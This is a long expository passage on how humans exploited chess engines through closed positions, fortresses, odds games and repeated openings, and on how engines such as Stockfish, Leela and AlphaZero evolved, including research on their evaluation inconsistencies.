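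Kramnik played Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. He won the second and third games by playing conservatively for long-term advantages. In the second, he had exchanged queens by the eighth move. Like closing the position, exchanging queens reduces tactical chances, because the queen creates more of them than any other piece, but it leaves the pawns free to move. In the fifth game he lost a piece through a simple oversight. In the sixth, leading by a point, he sacrificed a piece for an attack, the kind of play engines defended against best, and Deep Fritz found a defence. Kramnik resigned in a position that later analysis suggests he could have drawn.

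Kasparov's match with Deep Junior in January and February 2003 gave less support to playing closed positions against computers. FIDE, the world chess federation, reported in *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* that he closed the position in the fourth game and then had to struggle for a draw. In the last game he agreed to a draw in a position that he would have continued against any human. According to FIDE's *Garry Kasparov Post Match Press Conference*, he explained that winning would take a very long time and that he was more likely to blunder the longer the game went on.

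Kasparov ran into that problem in November 2003, when he played four games against X3D Fritz, which, like Deep Fritz, was a version of Fritz. In the second game the engine itself closed the centre on its tenth move. Commentators thought this was just what Kasparov wanted, according to ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout*. He outmanoeuvred the engine but then lost the game because of one bad move.

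The third game is the clearest success for the method in any of these matches. Kasparov, playing White, pushed his c-pawn to c5 on move 6 and his b-pawn to b5 two moves later. Fritz had helped him by moving its a-pawn to a6 and then a5, and Müller suggests in his notes to the game (2003) that the second of these moves may already have lost the game. The centre locked soon afterwards. Black's only active plan was to advance the f- and g-pawns in front of the king, and Fritz never advanced them.

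On its 14th move Fritz set a trap by putting a bishop on d6, where a pawn could take it. After the capture, a knight would take White's pawn on b6 and leave the white queen with no escape. Kasparov did not take the bishop, and Fritz moved it back to e7. The Washington Times (2003) criticised the retreat as a sign that the engine had no idea what to do. Both moves fit the way Fritz worked, because its search was good at finding traps a few plies deep but gave it no basis for choosing a plan when there was no trap to find.

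Kasparov won a pawn and prepared to invade along the a-file with his rooks. The Fritz team resigned on move 45. ChessBase reported that the engine still evaluated White as only about a pawn and a half ahead, although nothing could stop Kasparov from getting a new queen or winning decisive material. He drew the last game and the match.

In 2005 Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, played Hydra, a much stronger opponent that ran on 64 processors with custom hardware. Adams had prepared much less than Kramnik had for Bahrain, and he drew one game and lost five. Under the standard rating formula, that score would be expected from a player rated about 420 points lower. Six games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the match showed that a top grandmaster could no longer expect to compete on even terms with normal preparation.

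Kramnik prepared better for his second match with Deep Fritz, in late 2006, and the terms allowed him to see its opening book. He steered the first five games into quiet positional play but won none of them. He drew four and lost the other only because he overlooked checkmate in one move. Needing a win to level the match, he chose the sharp Sicilian Defence in the last game and lost.

### What the method gained and cost

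Across the seven matches in the table, the humans won eight games and scored 18 of 42 points. Only two of those wins, the last game of 1996 and the third against X3D Fritz, came from locking up the board. The other six came from endgames, attacks and slow positional play without a locked centre. Locking the board could produce a crushing win, but Kasparov and Kramnik could not often make it work, even when they tried.

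In *How (not) to play chess against computers* (Sonas, 2003), the chess statistician Jeff Sonas compared engines' results by opening over the previous five years. He found that they did badly in the Sicilian and King's Indian defences, which players consider tactical, and well in the French Defence and Ruy Lopez, which they consider positional. This was the opposite of the usual view, though he allowed that there may have been too few games to be sure. The King's Indian often leads to a locked centre despite its reputation, so the engines' poor results there may support the case for closed positions. But the French also locks the centre in many lines, and the Sicilian usually doesn't, so the results in those two openings count against it.

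Sonas found a stronger connection with how players normally won. For grandmasters, wins involving a sacrifice made up about 10 or 11 percent of games against similarly rated humans. Van der Wiel, Benjamin and Yasser Seirawan had figures of 7 to 9 percent, and did much better against engines than their ratings predicted. Kasparov, Judit Polgar and Shabalov had figures about twice the average or higher, and did at least 200 points worse than predicted. Sonas concluded that attacking players should restrain themselves, but his figures cannot show that this would help, because they compare different players rather than the same player using two styles.

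Humans in general seemed to learn something about engines. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated engines mainly from games against each other, and Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, estimated that the best gained about 70 points a year on its list. Their results against humans did not keep up, and in August 2000 the association lowered every rating by 100 points. Its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, mentioned human learning as one of several possible reasons. According to Sonas, engines performed at 2647 against humans in 1998–2000 and only 62 points higher in 2001–2003. All of that gain came against weaker players, while those rated above 2550 did as well as before.

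Sonas also found that engines did progressively better as a match went on, but not as a tournament went on, and he thought fatigue was the most likely cause. This is the main drawback of closing the position, because a longer game gives a tired human more moves on which to make a mistake. Kasparov lost a game to a blunder in 2003, as Kramnik did in 2002 and again in 2006, while an engine could shuffle its pieces for twenty moves and still draw or win if its opponent then made a mistake.

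### Nakamura's win over Rybka

The best-known win by this method came in 2008, when Hikaru Nakamura, a young American grandmaster, beat Rybka, the strongest engine of the time, in an online game. Each player had three minutes for the whole game. Nakamura played Black and won in 271 moves.

Nakamura had practised this approach, which Dana Mackenzie, a mathematician and chess player, described in *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008). A reader had watched Nakamura give up pieces to block the position and then draw while a piece or two behind. The engine was rated about 3600 on the site and Nakamura about 3300. The rating formula gives the weaker side an expected score of 15 percent at a gap of 300 points, so he could gain rating points by drawing one game in every three.

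In *Life or something like it* (2008), Nakamura said that he was playing TransWarp, a computer account on the Internet Chess Club, to toughen himself rather than to gain rating points. Losing 10 to 15 games in a row to an engine, he said, hurt more than losing one or two to a top grandmaster. He also said that once the position was locked, he could save time by "premoving" for 150 moves, entering each move before the engine had replied.

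Copeland describes the stages of the win in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Rybka began with the Grob, a weak opening, and Nakamura did not try to punish it. He let the engine push its pawns forward and gain space until the pawns blocked each other everywhere. Evaluation functions normally reward space because it gives the pieces more room, but here the advancing pawns closed the lines those pieces needed.

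Nakamura then gave up both rooks, each for a less valuable piece. Rybka gained material, but rooks need open files to be effective and there were none, so the extra material was useless. The engine moved its pieces back and forth behind the pawns.

The closed position should have led to a draw. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim one after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. But an engine that scores its own position as better avoids a draw if it finds any move with a higher score, even a bad move. Suppose it scores itself 2.6 pawns ahead. For most of the fifty moves, the draw is too far ahead for its search to reach. Once the search reaches the end of the count, every line of quiet moves scores 0. A pawn push that loses a pawn still scores 2.6 − 1 = +1.6, because a pawn move restarts the count. Minimax therefore selects the push, calculating correctly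 from the mistaken score of 2.6.

Rybka made such a pawn break, a serious mistake that opened the position for Nakamura's pieces. The engine was also very short of time, and it missed a chance to set up a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold for a draw. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his remaining pawns to bishops, though queens would have won faster, and gave checkmate.

Rybka had already made the same error in a match against another engine, Zappa, so the weakness did not depend on Nakamura's speed or on having a human opponent. Zappa had no winning chances in one game, but its operator turned down a draw because, according to the chess.com article *what a way to win*, he knew Rybka would give up a pawn to avoid the fifty-move rule. Rybka did so and lost.

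The three-minute limit gave each player an average of two thirds of a second per move over 271 moves. Engines usually gained from fast play, but in a locked position it favored Nakamura, who could enter moves in advance while Rybka kept calculating. With hours on its clock, Rybka might have defended after the pawn break and held the draw. One game is also too few to estimate a win rate, and Nakamura's account of losing ten or more games in a row suggests that successes were rare. Later in 2008, after switching to a newer version of Rybka, TransWarp scored 1,422 points from 1,472 games (96.6 percent) against strong players, many of them grandmasters. Far from all of them tried to lock the pawns, but plenty of practice against the same engine had not given humans a reliable way to beat it.

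More thinking time might not have corrected the evaluation that caused the trouble. Mackenzie had once blundered into a blocked position against Fritz 7, having lost two rooks for lesser pieces. The engine shuffled its pieces for 49 moves, made a pawn move to restart the fifty-move count, shuffled for 48 more and made another pawn move. It conceded a draw on move 192. When Mackenzie gave a position from that game to the newer Fritz 9, it put White 2.6 pawns ahead, and still did after fifteen minutes, though he could find no way for White to make progress.

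### Why the methods stopped working

Kramnik thinks that within two or three years of his 2006 match, it had become impossible to beat a top engine. Deeper search was one reason, as it had been when Levy lost to Deep Thought. In the f-pawn example, an engine that searches sixteen plies instead of twelve finds the plan's benefit as well as its drawback, and can choose the plan without special knowledge of closed positions.

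Better evaluation mattered at least as much as speed. In August 2009 the engine Hiarcs, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It performed at about Deep Blue's level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second, one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Programmers had added knowledge about endgames and common middlegame patterns, and had learned which lines to search further and which to cut short. Some also tuned their engines to play against humans. Sonas names Gambit Tiger, a version of Chess Tiger built for this, and notes that the makers of X3D Fritz were said to have tuned it against Kasparov. He suggests that if engines did badly with all 16 pawns on the board, the programmer could lower the score of such positions so that the engine opened lines early.

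An opening book could also help an engine avoid closed positions before it began to calculate. In his notes to the last game of the X3D Fritz match, Greengard (2003) observes that computers almost always began with the king's pawn against humans because it tends to lead to open positions. In the second game of that match, the Fritz team had also prepared a line that kept queens on the board.

These measures helped keep engines out of closed positions but did not improve their play in them. An opening book could not always prevent such positions, as Fritz closed the centre itself on move 10 of the same second game. Tuning an engine against blocked positions was also risky. TransWarp's operator raised its "contempt" setting, which makes an engine score a draw as worse than equality, partly to help it break blockades. But a higher setting also makes an engine more likely to open a position when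 a draw is the best it can get, which was how Rybka had lost to Nakamura. Mackenzie proposed a routine to detect blockades and avoid them when the engine was ahead, but could not say when it should take effect in a position that was almost blocked.

Rybka still played closed positions badly in September 2008, when it met the grandmaster Vadim Milov in a handicap match. In one game it started without its f-pawn, and the position closed early. ChessBase's *the milov vs rybka handicap match* records that Rybka made delaying moves while Milov slowly built an attack on the king's side, where he had the extra pawn. Rybka looked for counterplay too late. Because of the handicap, this was not an exploit. Milov had White in both games without material odds, drawing one and losing the other.

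## Chess engines with learned evaluation, 2017 to 2026

Rybka and its predecessors misjudged locked positions partly because programmers had to write their evaluation rules by hand. In 2017 AlphaZero showed that an engine could instead learn to evaluate positions from self-play. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) puts its training at 44 million games. Stockfish 8, which won none of its 100 games against AlphaZero, still used a weighted sum of hand-written features.

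AlphaZero was best at the long-term judgements that had troubled engines since Levy's time. Klein writes that in some games it gave up pieces for lasting advantages that ordinary engines could not find. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) mentions that it also often pushed its h-pawn to h6 when the opposing king had castled on that side. A white pawn on h6 keeps the black king off g7. This wins nothing at once, but it may help thirty plies later, when the king needs that square to escape checkmate. A weighted sum can give the pawn a fixed bonus, but the pawn's real value depends on which other pieces remain and where they stand. A network can learn this from the results of many games.

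### A small network inside Stockfish

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, follows AlphaZero's method. Its network is large and slow, so it examines few positions. In 2020, Stockfish's developers instead kept alpha-beta search and added a network small enough to run on an ordinary processor at every position the search reaches. The design came from computer shogi and is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network".

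Each input to the network stands for one fact, such as "White's king is on g1 and a black knight is on f6", and is either on or off. The first layer keeps running sums, and each active input adds its own weights to them. Stockfish's original network had 256 sums for each player. At the start of a game there are 30 pieces besides the kings, so computing one player's sums from scratch takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. When a knight moves to an empty square, one input turns off and another turns on, so the engine subtracts one set of weights and adds another, which takes 512 operations. It recomputes a player's sums from scratch only when that player's king moves. The later layers are tiny, so the whole evaluation is fast.

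Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, incidentally measured how much the network helped Stockfish. To match the strength of Leela with 400 visits per move, Stockfish 15.1 had to search about 81,000 positions per move with the network and about 4.1 million, or fifty times as many, with its old hand-written evaluation.

Stockfish soon moved ahead of Leela. In *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports that Stockfish beat Leela 53–47 in the final of season 20 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). They had five wins each after 70 games, but Stockfish won nine of the last 30 and Leela won three. In October 2026, Press and Golubev called Stockfish 18 the strongest engine.

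Long-term errors became rarer but did not vanish. Klein gives a position from a 1927 game by Max Euwe, later world champion, in which White should push a pawn to d5, gaining space in the centre but winning no material soon. Stockfish 12, the first version with the network, preferred a knight move until it had searched for some time. A post on Lichess, an online chess site, describes a game from the season 21 TCEC final in which Leela let Stockfish keep an extra pawn but left it effectively a rook down. Kasparov had done something similar to Deep Blue in 1996, but by the time of the TCEC game it took another engine to do this to a top engine.

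### Engines that contradict themselves

When an engine plays far better than any human, people can hardly check its scores one by one. Fluri and colleagues found a way around this. They took pairs of positions that must have the same value and compared the engine's scores. If the scores differ widely, at least one is wrong, even if no human can tell which. They used four rules:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, the value is the same before and after it.
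- **Rotated or reflected board.** If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, turning or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Swapped sides.** Giving White Black's position and Black White's, with the turn swapped too, changes nothing for the player to move.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the engine's own choice should leave its score almost unchanged.

The rotation tests used 200,000 random positions in which each side had the same four pieces. The other three tests used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Scores ran from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. The table gives the share of positions in which two scores that should have agreed differed by more than 0.5.

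| Rule | Leela, 400 visits | Stockfish, network, 81,000 positions | Stockfish, hand-written, 81,000 positions | Stockfish, hand-written, 4.1 million positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Forced move | 0.01% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Swapped sides | under 0.01% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Rotated or reflected | 0.09% | 1.8% | 6.9% | 0.4% |

Some of the tests with the hand-written function used fewer positions. Leela's figures are not comparable with Stockfish's, because Stockfish scores a very likely win as +1, while Leela gives +1 only to a forced checkmate, which makes Stockfish's contradictions look larger. The Stockfish columns can be compared with each other. With the same amount of search, the network was more consistent than the hand-written function on every rule, and much more so on rotated boards. But fifty times more search improved the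 hand-written function's consistency more than replacing it with the network would have.

More search helped Leela as well. When it evaluated positions with a single visit, its score changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2 percent of its recommended moves. This fell to 0.2 percent with 400 visits and 0.03 percent with 3,200. Going from 400 to 3,200 visits cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure.

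Later tests of Stockfish support the same conclusion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Méndez and colleagues, who tested more than 40,000 positions and found contradictions under every rule they tried. Martin and colleagues reproduced the contradictions at the original search depth of ten plies, but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper. They reported that for each position there was a depth beyond which the contradictions disappeared. Like the horizon errors of the 1970s, these contradictions therefore become less frequent as an engine searches deeper.

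Random sampling understates how many such errors exist. Fluri and colleagues also searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which kept the boards that Leela scored least consistently, swapped pieces between them and made small random changes. With 1,600 visits, Leela's scores for a board and its rotation differed by more than 0.5 in 0.05 percent of random positions. In three runs of the algorithm, the share was between 0.2 and 0.5 percent.

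### From a wrong score to a won game

Most of these errors would be useless to an opponent. To reach one of the rotated boards, a player would have to clear all sixteen pawns while the engine chose half the moves. A wrong score matters only if it changes the engine's move. The engine also searches again on every turn, so the error has to persist as the decisive event gets closer.

Errors in recommended moves are more dangerous because the engine would play the move. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate.

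Such chances are rare, though. At 400 visits, the score dropped or rose by more than 0.5 after about 3 recommended moves in 10,000, or about one game in 80 if a game contains 40 positions like those tested. At 3,200 visits the rate was below 1 in 10,000, or less than one game in 250, and Leela searches far more than that in a serious game. The opponent would also have to recognise the mistake and know how to punish it. Above all, an exploit has to lead the engine into its error from the first move, and Fluri and colleagues searched for bad positions without looking for ways to reach them.

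### Leela without a knight, rook or queen

Humans still play Leela, but it now starts with fewer pieces than they do. Even an early version was too strong on equal terms. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* records that the American grandmaster scored 4 points out of 44 against it in fast games. In November 2023 the project opened a version on Lichess that starts without a knight (Leela Chess Zero, *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, 2023). Versions without a rook or queen followed, and by December 2025 they had together played more than a million games.

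The table lists the main results. Times are minutes for the game plus seconds added per move. Leela usually took a second or two per move.

| Date | Human side | Missing piece | Human's time | Human wins | Draws | Leela wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | mostly 3+2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
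| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| November 2025 | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | rook | 90+30 | 5 | 8 | 18 |

Navara, a Czech grandmaster, prepared much as Kramnik had for Deep Fritz. He played through more than 250 of Leela's games and settled on five rules, which Sadler (2024) lists in *GM David Navara*. He would keep his king safe, exchange queens, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid weaknesses and watch his clock. He won both games at the slowest time limit, then shortened his own time to make the match closer.

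That version used an ordinary Leela network. The team then trained a special one on games at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong humans (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). The effect shows in the next match, against Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. At 3+2, Navara had scored 4½ points from six games against the ordinary network, and Liang scored 2 from ten against the special one (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025).

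Thinking time mattered just as much. Benjamin, who had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue, practised against the knight-odds version with ten minutes per game plus three seconds per move. By the eve of his match he had one win, 14 draws and 62 losses, or 10 percent of the points. In the match, with an hour per game, he scored 56 percent. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes this result from Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds versions on his home computers. Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura, who had beaten Rybka in 2008, won one game, drew two and lost 13 with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move.

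Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that, at long time limits, a fair opponent for Leela would be rated about 2600 at knight odds and 2400 at rook odds. Everyone who won at rook odds in Jerusalem played with at least 97 percent accuracy by Lichess's measure.

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, managed it, by 20 points to 14. Leela often steered for closed positions, where its opponents could not quickly find a way to win without giving material back. In the 1990s, humans had closed the board against engines because the engines could not find a plan in such positions.

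### Why deeper search made Leela worse

When giving odds, Leela plays moves that a perfect opponent would refute, which creates a problem for its search. Joshi measured how often Leela won without its queen against a fixed opponent, first with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search and then with his variant, search-contempt.

| Visits per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
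| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

In odds games, more ordinary search makes the engine play worse beyond a certain point because it finds the best reply to every trap. All moves then look lost, and the engine picks the one that would hold out longest against an opponent like Stockfish, as Kaufman (2025) explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The team therefore limited Leela to 800 visits at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds. After Benjamin won the first two games of his match, the team raised the knight-odds limit to 30,000, reasoning that a human with an hour to think would see more.

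Search-contempt instead limits only the search of the opponent's moves, so Leela can still search its own moves to any depth. Suppose a trap allows two replies, a natural one worth +0.5 to Leela and a refutation worth −0.9. Of the first ten visits, seven go to the natural reply and three to the refutation. Ordinary search then finds that the refutation is stronger and sends almost all later visits to it, so the trap's average value sinks towards −0.9. Search-contempt keeps the seven-to-three split, which makes the trap worth about 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.9 = +0.08. If the alternative is a safe move worth −0.6, ordinary search chooses the safe move and search-contempt chooses the trap. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against humans online.

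Leela is more exploitable when giving odds than in normal play, because it gambles on human mistakes. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this with always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors, which does well against an opponent who favours rock but loses to scissors.

### Repeating an opening until it wins

Players can exploit the odds versions by finding a line they handle badly and repeating it. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, published on Lichess, is an account by a Candidate Master (two titles below International Master) who uses the name ArnieChipmunk. He had already needed almost 100 attempts to beat the version that starts without a rook.

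He noticed that the version of Leela playing without its queenside knight followed normal opening theory. That worked well in closed openings but was risky in sharp ones, where a missing piece can turn a playable line into a losing one. He chose the Philidor Countergambit, an eighteenth-century opening in which Black pushes the f-pawn on the third move. He had written about it for a chess yearbook. Leela rarely began with the king's pawn, so he had to wait for a chance to play it. When he did, Leela entered the sharpest variation, in which Black can sacrifice a rook, as Paul Morphy had suggested in the nineteenth century. He lost the first few games, learned from them and finally won, though he needed dozens of moves to win a rook endgame with three extra passed pawns.

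Replaying a winning line works best against an engine that always plays the same move in the same position. A contributor to *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, found that one of the odds versions seemed to repeat itself from the fourth move. He memorised the first seven moves of a good line from earlier games and improved on the rest. A player on Lichess did the same from the normal starting position against a much weaker program. He replayed a line until it led to an easily won endgame, and could then enter the whole sequence in advance.

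These wins depend partly on the handicap. The Philidor Countergambit has a poor reputation when White has all the pieces, and Black would probably have lost without the extra knight. The wins are also partly an exploit, since the player need not be stronger than Leela overall, and anyone who copies the moves may get the same position as long as Leela repeats its own. Repeated attempts alone are not enough. The French player Anthony Wirig played 169 fast games at knight odds in one session without a win, according to a post that Restrepo (2025) quoted in the thread on Benjamin's match.

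The remedy is simple, because the team can see which lines lose. Kaufman (2024) wrote earlier in that thread that he regularly updates the opening books and removes bad lines. A reply in the forum discussion suggested that the queen-odds version might also need to choose its moves more randomly, so that opponents could not win from memory. Both measures would make the losing positions harder to reach, but would not correct the network's evaluation of them.

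### No trained adversary from the normal start

No published program trained to exploit a top chess engine appears to beat it reliably from the normal starting position. Fluri and colleagues reviewed known failures of superhuman game programs in 2023, and the trained adversaries they cited all played Go. Hu and colleagues likewise gave a Go program, KataGo, as their example in 2025.

This absence is weak evidence that no exploit exists, because a search can fail for other reasons, as the one by Timbers and colleagues did. Engine championships are no substitute for such a search, because the entrants try to play well against everybody, and a strategy that beats only Stockfish and loses to club players would never qualify.

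Chess should still be harder to attack than Go, for two reasons. Alpha-beta search examines short tactics almost exhaustively, so an adversary has to induce an error that the search doesn't detect until it is too late to repair. The engine can also fall back on a draw, which is usually the result of a mistake worth half a pawn, whereas in Go, under the scoring that researchers use, even half a point decides the game. A chess adversary must therefore provoke a larger error, or several in succession.

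The odds versions of Leela show that training against a particular kind of opponent works in chess, although their opponents are human. Joshi suggests applying the idea to engines by having both sides use search-contempt in self-play, which steers games toward positions that the network evaluates badly. Training on these positions might make the network harder to attack, but he has not tested this against an adversary.

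An adversary could also try to draw against Stockfish, a far stronger player, by steering it into a fortress that Stockfish scored as winning. A fortress holds even if the engine searches a few plies deeper.

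## Fortresses that chess engines score as won, up to 2026

Engines tend to score a fortress as a win because one side has extra material, even though that side cannot break through. Many of the closed positions in which Rybka and Fritz shuffled their pieces were fortresses or close to it, but fortresses can also arise in open endgames with few pieces.

### A fortress move by move

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, includes one of the simplest examples in its set of test positions. White has a king on b5, a bishop on f7 and pawns on e4, f5 and g6. Black has a king on f8 and pawns on e5, f6 and g7. White is a bishop ahead, but the position is a draw.

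Each white pawn stands directly in front of a black one, so no pawn can advance. The black pawns are all on dark squares, so White's light-squared bishop can never attack them. White's king cannot take the e-pawn, which the f-pawn defends, or the f-pawn, which the g-pawn defends. That leaves the g-pawn, which only Black's king defends.

White can try to drive that king away. Suppose the bishop goes back to e2 and White's king walks through c6 and c7 to d7, while Black's king moves between f8 and e7. With the kings on d7 and f8, Black's only legal move is to g8. White's king follows to e7, and Black's has to go to h8, where it still defends the g-pawn. If White's king attacks the pawn from f7, Black has no legal move but is not in check, so the game is drawn by stalemate. If White waits instead, Black's king goes back to g8, or is stalemated if the bishop covers that square.

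More bishops would not help White if they were all on light squares. The same test set includes a version that is still a draw with nine light-squared bishops, worth 29¼ points at 3¼ each.

### Why search does not find the draw

Suppose an engine counts only material and searches 20 plies. White can easily avoid stalemate and repetition for ten moves, so many lines end with White still a bishop ahead, which scores +3¼. Minimax selects these lines for White over drawn ones, which score 0, so the engine scores the position as +3¼. Searching 10 or 30 plies gives the same score.

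A deeper search eventually corrects a horizon error because it reaches the decisive event, but a fortress has no such event. Every line looks safe and materially winning, and no single line proves that progress is impossible. The proof has to cover all the lines together: the bishop stays on light squares, the black pawns stay on dark ones, and the king can always defend g7.

A computer could prove this by brute force. Since the pawns never move, the two kings and the bishop can be arranged in at most 64 × 64 × 32 ways. With either side to move, that makes about 262,000 positions, few enough to check completely. Endgame tablebases, which store the exact result of every position with only a few pieces, also rely on exhaustive checking and give the right answer for the fortresses they cover. An ordinary search follows lines to a certain depth and relies on the evaluation function from there,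 without checking that it has covered every position that can arise.

### The fifty-move rule as an indirect cure

The search does eventually reach the draw, once the end of the fifty-move count is within its depth. Here White has nothing to capture and no pawn to move, so every line then scores 0.

Many engines, including Stockfish, also reduce their scores gradually as the fifty-move count rises. If an engine takes off half a percent of the original score per ply, +3.25 falls to +2.60 after 40 plies of shuffling and to +1.95 after 80. When White has a useful pawn move or capture, playing it restarts the count and the score recovers, so the engine chooses lines that make progress over lines that only keep the extra material. In a fortress no line makes progress, and the score falls gradually towards zero.

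The fifty-move rule corrects the score only after the engine has made its mistake, which is to enter the fortress position. The engine might do this by choosing a bishop that could not win instead of a slower plan that could. To detect the mistake through the rule, it would have to search a hundred plies past that choice. The rule can also hurt the engine, as it did when Rybka gave up a pawn against Nakamura to restart the count.

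### Scores that stop rising

Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, proposed identifying possible fortresses by how an engine's score changes as it searches deeper. In most winning positions, the score rises because the engine finds ways to win more material or promote a pawn. If the score is high but stays level from some depth onwards, and several moves have almost the same score, the position may be a fortress.

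Their main example is a game that Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai played in 1970. Hazai, losing with Black, moved his queen to where a knight could take it. Petrosian took it, and Hazai recaptured with a pawn and then locked the rest of the board, leaving Petrosian with a queen against a bishop but no way to break through. White could have won by leaving the black queen alone and slowly winning a pawn on the other side of the board. All the leading engines of 2012 also took the queen. Once the board was locked, Rybka put White's advantage at between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies.

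Guid and Bratko then tested Rybka and another leading engine, Houdini, on 12 fortresses from an endgame manual by the trainer Mark Dvoretsky. Both engines' scores levelled off in all 12, although Houdini's still fluctuated slightly.

Fortresses produced level scores in the test, but other positions can produce them too, and Guid and Bratko give two examples. In one, White can win by sacrificing two of its last three pawns, although it seems unable to get past a barrier and the scores of the engines' top-ranked moves stay level up to 20 plies. Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at 30 plies in its normal mode, though it did at 17 plies when set to calculate an exact score for every move. Guid and Bratko therefore suggest that an engine with a level score should examine all its moves, including those that lose material, and look for one whose score keeps rising.

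The other counterexample is the endgame of king and rook against king, which beginners learn to win. An older version of Rybka gave every winning position in this endgame the same score, 4.92, when it searched four plies or more. The scores were level even though the win was easy, because the evaluation function did not guide the engine towards checkmate. It therefore moved aimlessly, and at ten plies it failed to checkmate within fifty moves in 19 of 100 games. At two plies, its scores still varied and it won every game.

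Guid and Bratko offered the method mainly to correspondence players and composers, who have time to examine a suspicious position by hand. They did not build it into an engine or set a threshold for how steady a score must be.

### The Penrose positions

In 2017 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose publicised a fortress as a way to study what is distinctive about the human brain. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against White's king and four pawns. But Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns on one side of the board, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so they cannot attack White's pawns, which stand on light squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares too and not capturing the trapped rooks, and any first move that departs from this plan loses.

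Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions into the Penrose set. It contains this position and 16 variations, a second position based on a similar idea and its variations, and other blocked positions and endgame fortresses. An engine has to evaluate whether the side to move wins, draws or loses each one. It scores the position from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the score counts as correct if it is within 0.25 of the true value.

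In quick checks with a web version of Stockfish, which was not at full strength, Zahavy and colleagues varied Black's material in Penrose's drawn position. The changes could not affect the result, but they did affect Stockfish's evaluation. It scored the position as a draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two. With one bishop, it still scored the position as a draw after Black received three extra pawns, but not after a fourth. Stockfish also made the opposite error, scoring one winning position as a draw.

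In the main tests, each engine ran a short and a long search. Stockfish and Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, searched each position for 2 or 20 minutes. The researchers' retrained AlphaZero used 1 million or 100 million visits. The last three rows are for a team of AlphaZero players trained to play differently from one another.

| Engine | Solved, short search | Solved, long search |
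|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero | 41% | 45% |
| Team: first player alone | 41% | 50% |
| Team: one player chosen by its search results | 42% | 50% |
| Team: at least one player correct | 43% | 55% |

Searching a hundred times more gained AlphaZero only four percentage points. Stockfish 15 gained more, so long searches do settle some of these positions. Crystal had a large advantage over Stockfish 15 in short searches, but it almost disappeared in long ones. Crystal's special code may explain this advantage, but Crystal also skips fewer lines than Stockfish, which helps with unusual positions in general.

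The engines did worse than a program that always answered "draw" would have done. By the researchers' solutions, 46 of the 53 positions are draws, so such a program would score 87 percent. The comparison shows how strongly the engines' evaluations followed the material.

### Learning one fortress at a time

Zahavy and colleagues also trained a smaller version of AlphaZero to find out why the positions were hard. With 1 million search visits, it solved under 4 percent of the set. The network initially evaluated Penrose's position as a win for White, who has only pawns, but after a search the evaluation changed to a loss for White.

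The researchers then started half of AlphaZero's training games from puzzle positions, without giving it any solutions, and it solved 96 percent of the Penrose set. Because the network receives the fifty-move count as an input, they also started some games with the count already at 20, 40, 60 or 80 plies, which made the draw closer and easier to learn from. Together with more random moves in training, this raised the figure to 100 percent. They concluded that computers can solve these positions, and that AlphaZero had failed earlier because its games against itself had never included anything like them.

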